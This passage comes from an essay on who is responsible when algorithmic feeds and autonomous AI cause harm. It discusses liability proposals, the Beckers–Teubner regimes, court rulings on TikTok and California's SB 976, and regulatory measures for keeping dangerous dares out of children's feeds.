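List applies the same reasoning to machines. He proposes that regulators license an autonomous AI system for high-stakes work only if it can answer for its actions in the sense above, or if its legal representatives take full responsibility. Assets or insurance would have to back this responsibility so that victims could collect compensation. He also mentions a proposal to fit such systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct their decisions. Where a moral machine is unrealistic, he would consider strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless. He wants to stop people from escaping liability by blaming the algorithm.

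His examples are mostly cars, medicine, finance and weapons, but he leaves it to society to decide what counts as high-stakes. If a regulator counted children's feeds as high-stakes, TikTok would have to either show that its ranker can recognise a dangerous dare and hold it back for that reason, or accept liability for the injuries, which would be much easier to arrange.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects both options. It argues that moral machines may be technically out of reach, and that waiting for them could cost lives. Human doctors injure and misdiagnose many patients, so a diagnostic program that does better is worth having even if it has no grasp of morality, and regulators can test it and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. (The comment also treats AI that can reason at all as largely conceptual, which is no longer true,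 but a system can reason well without caring whether an action is wrong.)

The comment also objects to strict liability. The argument for using it to fill a responsibility gap assumes that nobody is fully responsible, so a law that makes somebody pay as though they were assigns that person more responsibility than they have. In a company, some members have agreed to answer for the organisation and have the power to direct it. There is no such obvious choice for a medical program that keeps learning after its sale, because the programmers have lost contact with it and the hospital cannot follow every change. The comment suggests no-fault insurance instead, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

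This objection is much weaker against a platform. TikTok still runs and retrains its ranker, sees what it recommends and earns the advertising revenue. Insurance also wouldn't change the feed unless premiums rose with the number of children injured, and a platform paying such premiums would be in nearly the same position as one under strict liability.

### Why blaming the system may excuse the people

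Opponents of system-level responsibility argue that organisations seldom do harm without somebody having made a decision that mattered, and that blaming "the system" hides that person among thousands of others. Even the ferry is a poor example of a harm without culprits. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut, but managers turned them down, and the ferry later sailed with its doors open.

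Facebook's managers likewise refused or delayed fixes that their staff proposed. If we say the loop spread the angry posts, we treat the executive who turned down a fix and the user who clicked on a post as parts of the same loop. But the executive knew far more and could have changed the result for everyone.

A loop also has no money, no office and no officer who can accept court papers. It cannot apologise or explain itself. Any penalty would have to fall on its parts, which on Cristianini and colleagues' account include the viewers, so a fine on the loop that injured the girl would fall partly on her. Staff who expected an abstract system to take the blame would also have less reason to be careful.

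These objections are very strong against holding the loop responsible, but weaker against holding the company responsible, because a company has assets, officers and a legal address, and punishing it doesn't rule out punishing its managers too. British law eventually took this route. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows a jury to convict an organisation because of how its senior management ran it, without first finding an individual director guilty. Prosecutors can still charge individuals with manslaughter.

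### Treating people and machines as one enterprise

Two legal scholars, Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, propose something in between in their 2021 book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*. They do not want to give machines full legal personality, but they also doubt that the law can always trace a harm to one person's mistake. They distinguish three situations:

- **A program acts for somebody.** The person or firm that uses the program is liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's.
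- **People and a program act together, and nobody can separate their contributions.** The law treats the human–machine association as a collective enterprise and applies enterprise liability.
- **Many programs interact, and nobody can trace the harm to any one of them.** The law treats them as a pool of risk, and a collective fund pays the victims.

Applying the first rule requires a way to decide when a program has done wrong. List reports a reviewer's suggestion to borrow the standard from negligence law, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. A program could therefore fall short of the standard, and make its owner liable, without understanding anything about morality.

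The girl's case fits the second rule best. Her family would have to show that the feed as a whole had harmed her, but not whether the fault lay in the ranker's weights, the engineers' launch rule or the clicks of earlier viewers. The platform would be the natural party to pay, since it runs the enterprise and keeps the revenue. Other viewers contributed clicks, but they don't control the feed or profit from it.

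For a feed run by a single company, this is nearly the same as ordinary company liability, and the main gain is that the family has less to prove. The third rule adds more. If the pricing programs of a hundred landlords learned to keep rents high without exchanging data, no tenant could show which program had cost her money, but a fund that all the landlords paid into could still compensate her.

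Storrs-Fox reaches a similar position by considering blame instead of compensation. He would often require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only as members of groups that include people, so that a group can be held responsible for what the AI does. He also requires these people to have a real say, on moral grounds, in what the ranker promotes, so merely employing them would not be enough.

### Whose choice a personalised feed is

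American courts have had to decide who is choosing when a feed recommends a video, though they treat this as a question about speech. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors, and Meta, Google and TikTok argued that this interferes with what they say to their users. TikTok, for example, said that it uses its feed to tell people that a video fits the company's values and that they will probably find it informative or entertaining.

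Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, rejected the argument. In his view, the companies have decided to show each user whatever will interest that user, but they leave a predictive model to determine what that is. A user sees a series of cat videos because the model predicts they will interest that user, not because the company's board thinks cats are good. He describes the feed as "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. He contrasts this with the rules against nudity or hate speech, where people at the company have decided what they disapprove of and written it down.

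The companies replied that people are involved throughout and chose engagement as the goal. Davila did not dispute this, but held that choosing to maximise engagement isn't a message, and that human involvement cannot turn something that expresses nothing into speech. Under the ruling, the company is probably not speaking through its personalised feed. But it can still be acting, just as a landlord who lets software set the rent is still acting.

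Comparing a feed to a mirror is misleading about what causes the feed to look the way it does, because the feed also depends on the company that runs it. When Facebook made a long comment worth 30 likes, a user whose interests hadn't changed would have seen different posts. Somebody at the company has to decide how much a predicted like or comment counts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the judge did not focus on the many steps in this process. The comparison also leaves out the feed's effect on users. The experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed changed their political opinions.

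Supporters of both sides have again drawn attention to the company's role. *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported California in court, says companies build profiles of their users and tell the algorithms to show each user whatever held the attention of similar people. On EPIC's description, the company instructs the algorithms, even if it expresses nothing by doing so.

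Davila also remarks that a platform's recommender may promote the same self-harm content that its written rules condemn. In List and Pettit's theory, a group agent is expected to notice and correct conflicts among its judgments. A company that left this conflict alone for years would be a worse example of a unified agent, but it could hardly claim that it had never considered whether the content was harmful.

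Two other cases give different answers about who chooses what a feed shows. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The court compared platforms that apply their own content rules to newspaper editors, so in that kind of feed the company is choosing. It left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In an earlier challenge to SB 976, the appeals court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences.

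In *Anderson v. TikTok*, also from 2024, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the blackout challenge. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on the girl's personalised page. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect the company. The court added that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video. On this reasoning TikTok chose the video for her, whereas on Davila's the model derived the choice from what she and others had done.

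The companies cannot easily have the benefit of both positions. If a feed is their speech, the First Amendment may protect it from California's law, but *Anderson* makes them answerable for what it recommends. If it is only a mirror, California can restrict it, but the companies have a better argument that a harmful video is somebody else's content. A company can still defend both positions without contradicting itself, because Congress wrote Section 230 partly to protect websites that make editorial choices.

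Injured users may not need to settle whether the feed is speech, since they can treat it as a badly designed product. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states rejected claims by Meta and TikTok that Section 230 made them immune from thousands of addiction lawsuits, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that more than 3,300 such suits were before California's state courts in June, all of them against companies (Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's parent).

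Davila's mirror ruling is preliminary, and he acknowledges that further evidence could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. He left them in force during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California has asked the appeals court to uphold the restrictions, according to Davis's *California To Court*.

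### What a regulator could do about one video

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the blackout challenge out of children's feeds. The five views of where the agency lies suggest different places to start.

| Where the agency lies | What to try first | How the video could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The platform and its users together | Change the metric that the whole system works towards | Creators learn to exploit the new metric |
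| The company | Fine it enough to make the unsafe feed unprofitable | The company pays and carries on |
| The people who run it | Penalise the manager who knew and refused a repair | A successor inherits the same targets |
| Nowhere, because it is a self-sustaining process | Change the rule for launching features on every platform, or ease competition | Children move to an app that the rule doesn't cover |
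| The trained model | Retrain it and test a fixed copy | Retraining on new clicks restores the habit |

Several of these have precedents. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets prosecutors charge a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the company answers the regulator's requests for information. New Mexico's order against Meta combined a payment with changes to the product.

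A fine deters a company only if it is large enough to outweigh the profit, given the chance of being caught. If an unsafe feature earns $50 million and the regulator catches one in five such features, the fine has to exceed $250 million before the company expects to lose money. Even then, the manager who decides whether to launch the feature may care more about a bonus that depends on watch time. So a regulator who thinks the company is the agent still has a reason to look at how it pays its managers. Likewise, an individualist has a reason to support fines if shareholders respond by replacing the managers responsible.

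Competition between the platforms is harder to ease by order, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to stop rewarding children's watch time. A common rule from the regulator would remove much of the competitive pressure without an agreement.

All five views can support the same measure. The regulator could require every platform to count how often known dangerous dares reach minors, block any launch that raises the count, and name an executive who signs off the results. For Cristianini and colleagues, this changes the system's goal. For List and Pettit, it gives the company a new goal and the information to pursue it. An individualist would want the rule because the named executive can no longer plead ignorance. For Critch, it changes which features survive, whoever works at the platform. The rule would also affect the trained model if the count were used as a penalty in training,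 though a regulator who suspected the model of having its own policy would still want to test a fixed copy.

The platform should count how many teenagers see videos of dangerous dares, because injuries are too rare to show up in a test. Suppose that these videos injure one teenager in ten million each week. In a week-long test on half a million teenagers, the expected number of injuries would be 0.05, so a new feature could double the risk without anyone noticing. But if one teenager in a thousand sees such a video, about 500 teenagers in the same test would see one. A rise to 600 would be about three times the difference that chance usually produces between two groups of that size. The count would still miss videos of a new dare that neither the software nor the staff could yet recognise.

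For everyday welfare, a strict veto on harmful launches leaves both the platform and its viewers worse off than a sensible trade-off. On the invented platform with 200 experiments, staff who shipped only the changes that raised both engagement and welfare would ship about 40 and gain about 28 units of each. Under the earlier rule, which uses the sum of the two effects, they would gain about 47 units of each.

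A regulator might still prefer the veto, because a platform that chooses the weights in a trade-off can give welfare almost no weight. The veto is better justified for a video that can kill a child, because no amount of extra watch time would make up for the death.

The five views still differ on how widely such a rule must apply. If the company or its managers are the agent, a court can impose the rule on Meta alone and expect it to be mostly effective. If competition drives the process, the rule has to cover Meta's rivals too. The New Mexico judge had a similar worry when he declined to restrict autoplay at one company while the others kept it.
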